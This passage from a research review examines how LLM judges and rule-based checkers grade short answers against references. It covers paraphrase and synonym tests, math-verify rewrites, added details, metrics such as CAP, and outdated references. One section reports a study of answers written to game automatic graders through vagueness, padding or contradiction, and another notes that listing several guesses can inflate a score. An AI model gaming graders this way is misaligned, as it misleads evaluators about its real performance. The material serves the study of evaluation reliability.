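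Ludwick and Hsiao make the related criticism that the harness uses the same kinds of edit to test every judge, even though adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. Their system designs its edits for each judge. They used both systems to rank how well 11 judges assess faithfulness, meaning whether a text is true to its source, and compared the rankings with the judges' performance on human-labelled examples. The rank correlation was 0.85 for their system and 0.10 for the harness.

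### Synonyms that change the answer

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested something closer to the kind of grading described here. They had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' answers to science questions, giving it the question, a reference answer and the grading guidelines. They then altered the answers with a text-editing library and had the model grade them again.

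Paraphrasing whole answers had a negligible or slightly positive effect on accuracy. Typos, simulated scanning errors and added filler words lowered it, and swapping individual words for synonyms lowered it most. A synonym swap is a smaller change than a full paraphrase, but the software picked words at random and didn't reliably choose replacements that fitted the sentence. In one answer, it replaced "motor" with "alarm".

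"An alarm turns the wheels" doesn't mean the same thing as "a motor turns the wheels", so the grader was right to change its verdict. Deng and colleagues examined two rejected answers and noted that a swap could change the meaning or break the grammar, which they suggest as a possible reason for the overall drop. Without a human check of every altered answer, we can't tell how much of the drop came from grading errors.

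The grader was also fairly unreliable on the original answers. When it had to choose between correct and incorrect, it agreed with the human labels on 76% of answers, with a kappa of 0.51. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues had it grade each answer ten times. From their results we calculate that the ten verdicts were unanimous on only about 86% of answers. Some verdicts would therefore have changed without any edit, but the synonym test measures accuracy and agreement and does not compare the rate of changed verdicts with the rate expected from regrading alone.

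### Adding errors to a paraphrase

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a grader notices changes of meaning, using five versions of each answer. A language model first wrote a faithful paraphrase, then added errors in four stages, such as wrong dates, names and places. Each version kept the errors of the one before. A good grader should give the paraphrase the highest score and lower the score at each stage.

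The test used 100 questions from Natural Questions, with the long reference answers of 250 to 700 characters. Six language models scored the versions of each answer from 1 to 5 against the reference. The comparison also included RAGAS, in which a model splits both answers into single claims and checks each one separately.

A perfect grader would have a Kendall's tau of −1 between stage number and score. The six judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, while RAGAS with GPT-4o mini, which checks claims one by one, reached −0.95. All the judges therefore tended to lower their scores as the errors increased, but RAGAS tracked the errors more closely. The judges are fairly old because the 2026 paper repeats the experiments of a 2025 workshop paper.

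A high correlation doesn't show that a grader scores paraphrases fairly. The grader could mark every faithful paraphrase one point too low and still put the five versions in the right order. Gharsallah and colleagues say they did not test changes that preserve the facts, and they propose testing them as a next step. They mention that Prometheus 2, a model trained for judging, often penalised correct answers too heavily.

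In the human check, two evaluators compared the model's versions with a human expert's for 20 questions, without knowing which was which. For the faithful paraphrases, 95% of the comparisons ended in a tie, which suggests that the model paraphrased about as well as the expert.

The long answers also make the test hard to apply to short factual questions. For example, one question asks who the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged versions get dates and details wrong but still mention British rule, and only the last changes it to Spanish rule. If the reference were just "Britain", a grader could reasonably accept the first three.

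### Rewrites that are equivalent by construction

Some rewrites of a mathematical answer can't change its value, so nobody has to check them case by case. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3, and a full stop after a number doesn't alter it. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used such rewrites to test programs that check mathematical answers against a reference. Any rejection of an equivalent rewrite is a false rejection.

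Xin started from 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic, and applied 43 kinds of change. Some of the changes made the answer wrong, to test for false acceptances. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts. About 114,000 of them concerned equivalent rewrites of kinds that the checker claims to handle, and these gave the following results:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rewrites that received a verdict |
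|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three checks in turn: text, numerical value, algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, set to read the LaTeX typesetting language | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show results from the same software, math-verify, with different settings, and their grades differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Two papers could therefore both report using math-verify and still grade the same answers very differently.

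The three-part checker never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because it couldn't read the text. Xin counts these failures separately because fixing them requires making the program read more formats, not loosening its criteria for equality.

Most of the other failures had little to do with mathematics. With the LaTeX setting, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections, and a full stop at the end was enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection. That share is high partly because half of the rewrites in this test altered spacing or punctuation. But the checker also rejected those rewrites more often. We calculate that it rejected 37% of them and about 3% of all the others.

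The three-part checker also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. When the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It accepted none of these answers when the reference was smaller. The other three checkers rejected every answer that was off by one.

The four figures, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, don't come from exactly the same set because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is claimed to handle. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the three-part checker moves slightly ahead of the string rules.

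These percentages also don't measure how many correct answers a checker would reject in an ordinary test, because real models don't use all these formats equally often. Xin doesn't estimate the effect on the models' scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

### What remains unmeasured for short factual answers

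Provably equivalent rewrites are harder to find outside mathematics. A program can safely turn "0.5 m" into "50 cm", but it needs outside information to determine whether "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Babasaheb Ambedkar" are the same person. Short factual answers therefore need the human check. No published test appears to apply that check to reworded short answers and then regrade them with current judges.

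Some recent results put an upper limit on how often wording could cause grading errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes a set of 624 answers in which judging against references produced 66 verdicts that were too strict and 5 that were too lenient. Most of the strict errors occurred where the reference was incomplete. Wording could therefore explain fewer than 33 of the strict errors, or about 5% of the answers, and some of these may have had other causes.

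*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 short factual answers, so either judge probably does not often reject a paraphrase that the other accepts. But if both wrongly rejected the same unusual wording, that would count as agreement, and the error would not show up in the comparison.

We still don't know how often a current judge rejects a correct short answer only because its wording changed, after subtracting the verdicts that change when identical text is graded again. We also don't know which changes cause the most errors, and the rate could differ for initials, different units, a different form of a word and a full sentence in place of a name. Measuring low rates takes far more than ten answers. If rewording changed 2% of a judge's verdicts, a test with ten answers would show no changes about four times in five, while a test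 with 500 would show about ten changes.

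## Added names, dates and explanations

A language model that answers in its own words often gives more than the question asked for. Suppose a question asks why a company postponed a satellite launch. The reference is "the chief engineer resigned", and the candidate is "chief engineer Maria Lopez resigned". The candidate gives the right reason and adds a name, but a grader that has only the reference can't tell whether the name is right.

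String rules give the same result in either case. Exact match rejects the candidate, and so does containment, because the name interrupts the wording of the reference. If we ignore "the", the candidate has all three words of the reference and two extra, so precision is 3/5, recall is 1 and token F1 is 0.75. Any other first name and surname would give the same score. A person or a language model can separate the reason from the name, but then needs a rule for handling the name.

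### One answer under different rules

Thakur and colleagues told their human raters to accept answers with more information than requested, as long as the extra information was not incorrect and did not conflict with the rest of the answer. Their example is "December 20, in Paris" when "December 20" would be enough. Under this rule, the answer about Maria Lopez passes only if that is the engineer's name, so the rater has to know the name or look it up.

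Bulian and colleagues' definition of equivalence leads to much the same verdicts, because it excludes answers that add misleading information or excessive detail. A single correct name would hardly count as excessive detail, but a wrong name would be misleading. Their raters could check an added name only if the passage mentioned it.

Kendre and colleagues gave their annotators a more lenient rule, under which a correct answer stays correct even if it adds information that "may or may not be factual". In their example, the question is which brand of soda is in a picture, and the reference is "Coca-Cola". The answer being graded also describes Coca-Cola as the world's most popular soda and mentions more than 60 flavours, but the annotators can ignore these details.

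Haas and colleagues put a similar rule in the judge prompt for SimpleQA Verified, under which only the direct answer matters and anything beyond the reference is irrelevant unless it contradicts the reference. The 2026 prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* would have the same effect here, because it tells the grader to ignore errors in details outside the question.

| Rule | The name is right | The name is wrong | Nobody has checked the name |
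|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues' raters | Accept | Reject | Depends on what the rater knows |
| Bulian and colleagues' definition | Accept | Reject as misleading | Depends on the passage |
| Kendre and colleagues' annotators | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Haas and colleagues' judge prompt | Accept | Accept | Accept |

A judge and a human rater can therefore disagree even when both follow their instructions perfectly, so part of the measured disagreement between graders and people is due to different rules. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are correct but include a false detail. A judge using Haas and colleagues' prompt would accept those ten, and a rater using Thakur and colleagues' guidelines would reject them if they spotted the errors. Agreement could then not exceed 90%, even if the judge made no mistakes.

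The rules can differ even within one study. In one of their prompts, Kendre and colleagues told the judge to penalise "hallucinated or contradicted information", which their own annotators were free to overlook. On another collection of human verdicts, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agreed with people less under this prompt than under a simpler one. The penalty may not be the reason, because the longer prompt also told the judge to extract the key facts from each answer before comparing them.

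Thakur and colleagues tested judge prompts with and without detailed guidelines. The guidelines made little difference to how closely their three best judges agreed with people. Perhaps these judges already applied a similar rule, or few answers to the quiz questions contained a false addition.

### How often the choice of rule matters

Some of Yotkova and colleagues' results suggest that false additions to correct answers are uncommon on fairly easy questions. People sorted about 3,000 answers from three models into the eight classes of correctness and found 552 correct answers with valid extra information and 29 with false extra information.

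| Model | Correct, with valid extras | Correct, with false extras |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 213 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 114 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 225 | 16 |

Each model answered the same 1,000 questions. A grader that rejected every addition would have failed between 11% and 23% of a model's answers for including something true. The decision to accept or reject false additions would have affected at most 1.6% of a model's answers. True additions were common even though the prompt asked the models to be concise and not to elaborate.

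However, the questions came from school and undergraduate tests, and models probably get more details wrong on obscure topics. The 29 also includes only the false details that an annotator noticed.

Test makers can make some of these errors easier to catch by adding detail to the reference. If the reference were "the chief engineer, Ana Ruiz, resigned", a judge using Haas and colleagues' prompt would have grounds to reject an answer that named Maria Lopez. An answer that gave no name could still pass, because the prompt requires only the parts of the reference that the question asks for. Adding detail helps only with the details that the reference writer thought to include.

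The kind of addition also matters. In the prompt's examples about Barack Obama's children, an answer that adds the daughters' birth dates is correct, but "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. Adding Susan changes the requested list, as adding Cairo did to the list of European cities. The reference doesn't state that there are only two children, so the judge has to treat the reference's list as complete.

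### CAP, a metric that compares answers in both directions

Metrics that give a score instead of a verdict also have to handle additions. Yotkova and colleagues built one such metric, CAP (Context-Aware Precision), alongside their eight classes. Like other entailment graders, CAP combines the question with each answer to form a statement, but it compares the two statements in both directions. In each direction, the entailment model estimates whether one statement implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). A formula combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

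For any two statements $a$ and $b$, the score in one direction is

$$D(a \to b) = P_{\text{entailment}} + 0.30 \times P_{\text{neutral}}$$

where the two probabilities come from the entailment model. If $r$ is the reference's statement and $c$ the candidate's, the full score is

$$\text{CAP} = 0.85 \times D(r \to c) + 0.15 \times D(c \to r)$$

We can see how the weights work by assuming that the entailment model is always certain and always right. The statement about Maria Lopez implies that the chief engineer resigned, so $D(c \to r)$ is 1. The reference doesn't imply that the engineer's name was Maria Lopez, so $D(r \to c)$ is only 0.30:

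$$0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.15 \times 1 = 0.405$$

Now take a partial answer. The reference is "the chief engineer resigned and the rocket failed a test", the question asks for both reasons, and the candidate gives only the resignation. The reference implies everything in the candidate, but the candidate doesn't imply the whole reference:

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.895$$

The partial answer gets more than twice the score of the complete answer with an added name. Yotkova and colleagues instead rank answers with valid additions above partial answers. A tester who set a pass mark of 0.5 would accept the partial answer and reject the complete one.

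The next table compares these idealised scores with the averages for answers that people had labelled.

| Class | Idealised CAP | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Partial | 0.895 | 0.78 |
| Correct, with valid extras | 0.405 | 0.50 |
| Alternative-correct | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Contradictory | 0 | 0.04 |

The reported averages follow the same order as the idealised scores. In individual comparisons on the full test data between an answer with valid extras and a partial answer, CAP scored the one with extras higher only 16% of the time.

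The cause is the weight of 0.85, which applies to whether the reference supports everything in the candidate. A partial answer passes that check because it adds nothing. Bulian and colleagues' first condition, that the candidate contain all the relevant information in the reference, corresponds to the other direction, which has a weight of only 0.15. If we write $\alpha$ for the larger weight and $\lambda$ for the credit for neutral pairs, the partial answer's lead in the idealised case is

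$$(2\alpha - 1)(1 - \lambda) = 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two answers tie, and below that the answer with extras leads.

Yotkova and colleagues chose a weight of 0.85 because it best matched their ordering overall on 1,000 held-out examples, but the advantage was small. The rank correlation was 0.594, compared with 0.580 for equal weights. With either weighting, the average scores put 4 of the 25 ordered pairs of classes in the wrong order. A tester who cares about added detail could therefore use equal weights with little loss of agreement on this data.

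The problem is also smaller on answers that models wrote without being told which class to produce. GPT-4o's valid-extras answers averaged 0.40 and its partial answers 0.36. For Qwen3-8B, both averages were about 0.47. Partial answers scored higher only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 0.49 to 0.44. The partial answers in the main test data had to be strict subsets of the reference, the kind CAP scores most generously. Ordinary partial answers probably also contain details that aren't in the reference, so the reference doesn't imply the whole answer.

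CAP is better at telling true additions from false ones. It scored the answer with true additions higher in 69% of comparisons, while each of the five other metrics in the study did so in less than half. But CAP has no source of facts to check additions against. It can detect an addition that conflicts with the reference, such as Cairo in a list of European cities, but otherwise depends on what the entailment model learned in training. In the idealised calculation, the answer about Maria Lopez gets 0.405 whether or not the name is right.

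Yotkova and colleagues suggest splitting answers into smaller claims and comparing each with the reference. "The chief engineer resigned" would then match, and "the chief engineer was Maria Lopez" would remain as an unsupported claim. The tester could ignore, check or penalise that claim without changing the verdict on the reason.

### Wrong answers with convincing detail

Accepting extra detail carries a risk, because a long, confident answer can still be wrong. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study of 301 Google questions, InstructGPT was given no examples and tended to write long statements with supplementary information. People marked 86 of its answers as wrong, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source.

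| Grader | Accepted, of the 47 | Share of all 301 answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 30 | 10% |
| BEM | 18 | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 3% |

In one case, the question was who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. InstructGPT wrote a detailed answer naming Jack Nicholson, who won the following year. The unsupported claim here is the answer itself, not an added detail, so a rule about added details would not have decided all 47 cases.

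Many of these errors cancelled out in the average scores. InstructGPT as a judge accepted 17 more of these answers than people did, but it wrongly accepted at least 30, so it must also have rejected at least 13 correct ones. By the same calculation, GPT-4 accepted at least 9 wrong answers and rejected at least 17 correct ones, although its score for the model was only 2.6 points below the human score. The prompt for both judges gave the question, the reference and the candidate, and asked whether the candidate was correct, with no rule about additional claims.

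Later judges catch some kinds of false addition well. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each rejected about 90% of the answers that named too many people or things, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that also included James I. These answers made up less than 3% of the labelled errors, so the figure rests on few cases. They are also the easiest false additions to detect. The Tudor question, for example, asks for five monarchs, and the reference names them all. The experiment doesn't show how often judges notice false details about points the reference leaves out.

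Kendre and colleagues found a case in which GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer that came with a table. They attribute this to judges' known tendency to favour answers with concrete content. They also found that extra text can have the opposite effect on embedding metrics. When the reference is just "yes", a long correct answer gets a low similarity score because most of its text is unrelated to the reference.

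Their own metric, SMILE, is meant to correct for this by lengthening the reference. A small language model turns the reference "8" into a sentence such as "The conversion rate of an event is 8", and SMILE compares the candidate with that sentence. A second part of the score uses only the phrase in the candidate that is most similar to the original reference, so the rest of the candidate doesn't lower that part. On 225 answers, SMILE's correlation with human verdicts was 0.79 with the longer references and 0.76 without them. This design suits the annotators' lenient rule, because neither part checks whether the extra text is true.

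### How SimpleQA Verified changed its grader

Haas and colleagues revised OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt because current models often gave long answers even to narrow questions. To find out which answers confused the judge, they had it grade each response ten times at a setting that made its output highly variable. They then read the responses with the most mixed grades and found four recurring patterns:

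- The answer was correct but added information or corrected an assumption in the question.
- A number was approximately right.
- The model reported that the information did not exist or was hard to find.
- The model hedged or politely declined to give a definite answer.

For example, one question asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, and the reference is "Sri Prakasa". A model named him but added that he served until May 1950. The addition conflicts with the dates in the question but not with the reference. The new prompt instructs the judge to ignore such corrections to the question, along with other extra information.

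Long answers may also mention several possibilities. Under the new prompt, the judge grades the one the model eventually commits to, or marks the answer "not attempted" if the model never commits. For example, "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded correct, while a list of three possible pairs of names is graded not attempted, even if one pair is right. Without this rule, a model could raise its score by listing guesses.

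Permitted ranges in the references replaced an older rule that a numerical answer must match the reference to its last significant figure. Counts up to 50 must be exact, medium-sized quantities may differ by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. Under the old prompt, the judge rejected a figure of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle because the reference was 2,111,578. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

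The last change added more examples of how models decline to answer, so that the judge would grade them consistently as not attempted.

Haas and colleagues illustrate the new verdicts with examples but don't measure how often verdicts from the old and new prompts match people's. They look for problems by grading answers repeatedly, which reveals answers on which the judge's verdict varies but not wrong answers that it accepts every time.

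### Vague, verbose and self-contradicting answers

If graders ignore extra text, a model might gain by padding its answers or covering several possibilities. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested this with 3,565 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, without the answer options. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question normally and in three altered styles:

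- **Verbose:** a longer answer that was meant to keep the same content.
- **Strategic:** a vague answer with several possibilities when the model was unsure.
- **Forward:** the correct answer near the start, followed later by a conflicting one.

One question compares the light emitted by a lithium ion with the light from hydrogen. The normal answer states that the wavelengths are one-ninth as long. The strategic answer describes them as shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", but does not give the factor.

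Four small models graded the answers against the references. With one prompt they gave a verdict of 1 or 0, and with another they gave a score between 0 and 1. Khatore and colleagues report that the altered answers scored lower on average than the normal ones, except when Gemma-2-2B graded GPQA Diamond. Gemma-2-2B was unreliable in general and accepted every answer on some subsets of questions.

The detailed results are more mixed than this summary. For the strategic answers to GPQA Diamond, Khatore and colleagues report *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means the vague answers scored higher than the normal ones. With correct/incorrect verdicts, 5 of the 16 values are positive, including two for Qwen3-4B. With partial credit, 7 of 16 are positive, all for answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The largest value in either set is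 0.30, so vagueness never raised scores by much.

Khatore and colleagues conclude that correct/incorrect grading is harder to manipulate than partial credit. A strategic answer scored higher than the normal one on at most 9% of the GPQA Diamond questions when grades were 1 or 0, and on 13% to 49% with partial credit. The comparison favours correct/incorrect grading, because a rise of 0.1 counts as a success under partial credit, while a 1-or-0 grade has to change from wrong to right. The study also has no control in which the model answered normally twice, so some successes may have come from the model getting the question right on its second attempt.

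A lower score is the right result for some styles but not others. An answer that contradicts itself should be marked wrong, and so should one too vague to include the required fact. A verbose answer with the same content as a short one should get the same grade. If verbose answers scored lower, either the graders rejected correct answers because of their length or the models made more mistakes when they wrote more. The experiment has no human verdicts on the altered answers, so we can't tell which happened. It shows that these simple tricks rarely raise scores, but not that graders treat long correct answers fairly.

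### Results buried in long output

Grading is harder when the answer is one number among many. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) studied LAMBDA, a system of language-model agents that analyses data. Its output mixes code, intermediate statistics and comments, and each turn ends with suggestions for next steps. They gave it 153 tasks, each with a single number as the reference. A human reviewer read every full transcript and found that LAMBDA's answer matched the reference in 72 cases.

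The lenient grader, GPT-4o mini, looked for the intended answer in the output, then checked whether it was within 3% of the reference. If the first output contained no clear number, or too many, the program sent LAMBDA up to two follow-up prompts asking for only the number.

| Output that GPT-4o mini graded | Correct answers accepted, of 72 | Wrong answers accepted, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| With follow-up prompts | 70 (97%) | 0 |
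| First output only | 25 (35%) | 0 |

LAMBDA's measured score would have been 16% on the first outputs alone. It was 46% after the follow-ups and 47% by human judgment. Repeating the original question in the follow-up gave no further benefit, which suggests that the follow-ups helped mainly by specifying the form of the answer.

Failure to find a buried answer clearly explains only part of the fall from 97% to 35%. In 78 of the 94 tasks where the follow-ups produced a gradable answer, GPT-4o mini had detected no candidate number in the first output. It may have overlooked the number, or LAMBDA may not have stated a final answer yet. The human labels don't show which happened, because the reviewer read the whole transcript, including the replies to the follow-ups. One person assigned all the labels and could see the automatic grades early in the review.

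In one task, LAMBDA calculated the correct value, 4.4, but then added a numbered list of suggestions, so the output ended with irrelevant numbers. A program that takes the last number as the answer fails on output like this. Even with the follow-up prompts, a rule-based grader using that method accepted only 26% of the correct answers.

Zheng and Hsu raised this to 86% with a program that looks for the part of the output that shares the most words with the question or has phrases such as "the answer is". It keeps up to three numbers from that part and compares the closest one with the reference. A system could exploit this by offering three guesses, but the program accepted none of the 81 wrong answers in this study.

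It is simpler to have the model give the result separately in the first place. *TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tests memory systems for financial conversations, has the answering model return the value in its own field, so a grader can compare a short answer with a short reference. But if the grader reads only that field, a model can pass with the right number and a false explanation of where the number came from.

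## Correct answers missing from the reference, and references that are wrong

Even a short, clear answer can get the wrong grade if the reference is out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen give the example of a quiz question that asks for the largest city in Ohio. The stored references are variants of "Cleveland, Ohio", and the candidate is "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus". Cleveland is no longer the largest, so the candidate is right, but exact match and a judge that saw only the references both rejected it.

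The example shows a *reference gap*, a correct answer that differs in content from every stored reference answer. A paraphrase has the same meaning as the reference, so if one is right, the other is too. With a reference gap, the candidate answer is a different claim, which someone has to check separately. Sometimes both answers are right, as with two different lists of three European cities, and sometimes only the candidate is, as with Columbus.

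### Why understanding language better doesn't help

"Columbus" was the wrong answer to the Ohio question when Cleveland was still the largest city, but it is right today. If the question, the reference and the candidate answer stay the same, a judge that relies only on those three texts has to give the same verdict in both cases. It will therefore be wrong in one case, however well it understands English.

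Feng and colleagues saw the effect on 26 answers that a dataset labelled wrong but their own annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) sends answers that fail exact match to a language model. This doesn't make up for correct answers missing from the reference. If the reference answer is "Cleveland", comparing the two gives the model no reason to accept "Columbus", even if "Columbus" is correct. Human raters who only compare answers with a reference, like those in Thakur and colleagues' study, would probably reject it too.

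### Checking a dataset's labels against the facts

The Ohio question comes from EVOUNA, a dataset of five systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Wang, Cheng and colleagues, who built it for *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), describe their annotation as a check of factual correctness as well as agreement with the references. But in their written guidelines, they told annotators to judge each answer "according to the question and golden answers".

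The guidelines also told annotators to keep questions whose references contained only a factual error, and to drop those whose references were garbled or clearly didn't address the question. Wang and colleagues give "film" as an example of such an error, for a question about whether Star Wars was a book or a movie first. They also removed questions whose answers change over time, but missed the Ohio question.

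Feng and colleagues measured how often these labels disagree with the facts. They drew 998 EVOUNA answers, one per question, in nearly equal numbers from each combination of system, question set and label, so about half were labelled "incorrect". Nine graders scored all the answers before anyone relabelled them.

Two annotators then independently labelled 400 of the answers. They saw the question and answer but no reference, and looked up the facts themselves. A third person settled the 44 disagreements. After removing refusals and answers that nobody could judge, Feng and colleagues had 272 correct answers and 112 incorrect ones.

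The 400 answers included all 167 on which the study's new grader clearly disagreed with at least one of three language-model judges. The other 233 were a random sample of the rest. Feng and colleagues weighted the results to represent all 998 answers.

About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, and about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. Gaps in the reference answers may not explain all of the 30%, because misspelled answers also counted as incorrect under EVOUNA's guidelines.

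We calculate from the weighted counts that a grader matching EVOUNA's human labels perfectly would still reject about 22% of the factually correct answers in this sample and accept about 6% of the wrong ones. Its balanced error would be about 0.14.

The new labels are also open to dispute. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on the randomly drawn answers but only 0.50 on the 167 contested ones.

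### Which graders are too strict and which too lenient

Some of the graders return partial scores, so Feng and colleagues define the *strict error* as the average mark that correct answers lose and the *lenient error* as the average mark that wrong answers receive. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance.

| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
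|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 |
| Judge with five grades | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| Judge with a score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Judge with a yes/no verdict | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

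The string rules and the three judges are mostly too strict. BEM and PEDANTS, the two small trained graders, are mainly too lenient, and BEM's average score for wrong answers was almost 0.4. Exact match marked most of the correct answers wrong, probably because four of the five systems usually answered in sentences.

The yes/no judge rejected about 20% of the correct answers. A judge that matched EVOUNA's labels exactly would reject 22%, so the yes/no judge is about as strict as we would expect a careful reader of incomplete references to be.

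### How FactForm uses outside evidence

FactForm, the last grader in the table, is Feng and colleagues' own. It trusts a match with the references and looks for other evidence only when there isn't one. It works in four steps:

1. A language model sees only the question and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia. A program collects about 4,000 characters of relevant passages.
2. The model condenses the passages into a note of at most six sentences, or reports that they don't settle the question.
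3. A judge receives the question, the references, the note and the candidate, and fills in a form.
4. A program converts the completed form into a score.

The search doesn't use the candidate answer, so the answer can't bias the evidence in its favour. The same note can also be used to grade every answer to a question. In the study, 786 of the 998 notes contained the facts the question required.

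On the form, the judge first records whether the candidate commits to a single answer, and then whether that answer matches a reference. If it doesn't match, the judge reports whether the note supports or contradicts the answer. The judge uses its own knowledge only if the answer differs from the references and the note doesn't settle the matter. The table gives the score for each outcome, how common the outcome was, and how many of those answers people judged correct.

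| Outcome | Score | Share of answers | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
| Matches a reference | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
| No match, note supports the answer | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
| No match, note contradicts the answer | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
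| Only part of what was asked, note silent | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Different, note silent, judge thinks it correct | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
| Different, note silent, judge unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, note silent, judge thinks it wrong | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |

The last field asks whether the candidate contains a false statement about the very thing the question asks. If so, the program multiplies the score by 0.25, even for an answer that matches a reference. Call the result $B$. The judge also estimates the probability $h$ that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. The final score is

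$$s = 0.9B + 0.1h$$

The small weight on $h$ lets the score distinguish between answers that took the same path through the form. The answer "Columbus" matches no reference, but the note supports it and the judge finds no false statement, so $B$ is 1. Its final score is 1.00.

### What FactForm gained and what it cost

FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the yes/no judge, the best existing grader. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.019 to 0.050. Feng and colleagues froze the grader and set the success criteria before drawing the sample, and FactForm met every criterion.

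The whole improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. FactForm's strict error was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for the yes/no judge, but its lenient error was higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.027. If both kinds of error matter equally and these rates carry over to another test, we calculate that FactForm makes fewer errors overall when more than about 28% of the answers are correct. The yes/no judge would do better on a test hard enough that the share of correct answers falls below that.

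One of the new false acceptances was on a question about which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength equates to a gale. The reference is 8 and the candidate is 9, but the note loosely described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9, so FactForm gave the wrong answer a score of 0.98. FactForm also wrongly rejected an answer by being too literal. On a question about which team is nicknamed the "Black Caps", it gave "New Zealand Cricket" only 0.02 because the reference is the national cricket team, although the annotators had accepted the answer.

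FactForm did better than the judges only where the references were incomplete or outdated. On answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, its balanced error was 0.156, while the three judges scored between 0.316 and 0.346. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the yes/no judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. A tester with complete, current references would gain little from FactForm's extra searches, which raised the cost per answer from about $0.0008 to $0.0034.

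Letting the judge look beyond the references seems to have mattered at least as much as giving it a retrieved note. When Feng and colleagues removed the note and left the judge with its own knowledge, FactForm's balanced error rose only to 0.087. That is still 0.025 below the yes/no judge's error, a gap of about 70% of the full improvement. Adding the note to the yes/no judge's prompt lowered that judge's error to 0.095.

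This result may depend on the judge model, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main study. Feng and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-6.1 Terra, which declined to score many answers when it had only the references. On the 285 labelled answers that it scored under every prompt, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the three judges. The intervals for the differences include zero. These were the less contested answers, so the comparison leaves out many of the cases FactForm was designed for.

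### Judges that ignore the reference

Feng and colleagues let the judge use its own knowledge at one specific point, but other judges use theirs without being instructed to. In an early example from Wang and colleagues, the question asks for the first chief minister of West Bengal, and the reference is Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. GPT-3.5 accepted an answer that named Bidhan Chandra Roy, possibly because it relied on what it had learned in training.

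Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing references with wrong ones. They took 1,000 questions from each of three tests and 452 from a fourth, and had GPT-4o write two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. For example, when the question is how many campuses the University of California has, the original reference is 10 and the replacement is 126. A judge given the replacement should accept "126" and reject "10", since its task is to compare the answer with the reference.

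They chose the replacements in two main ways. A *random swap* uses another answer of the same type from the same test, so a person replaces a person. A *plausible swap* uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. In one question, the random swap replaces the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap replaces him with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

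The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the thirteen judges lost on two of the tests. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

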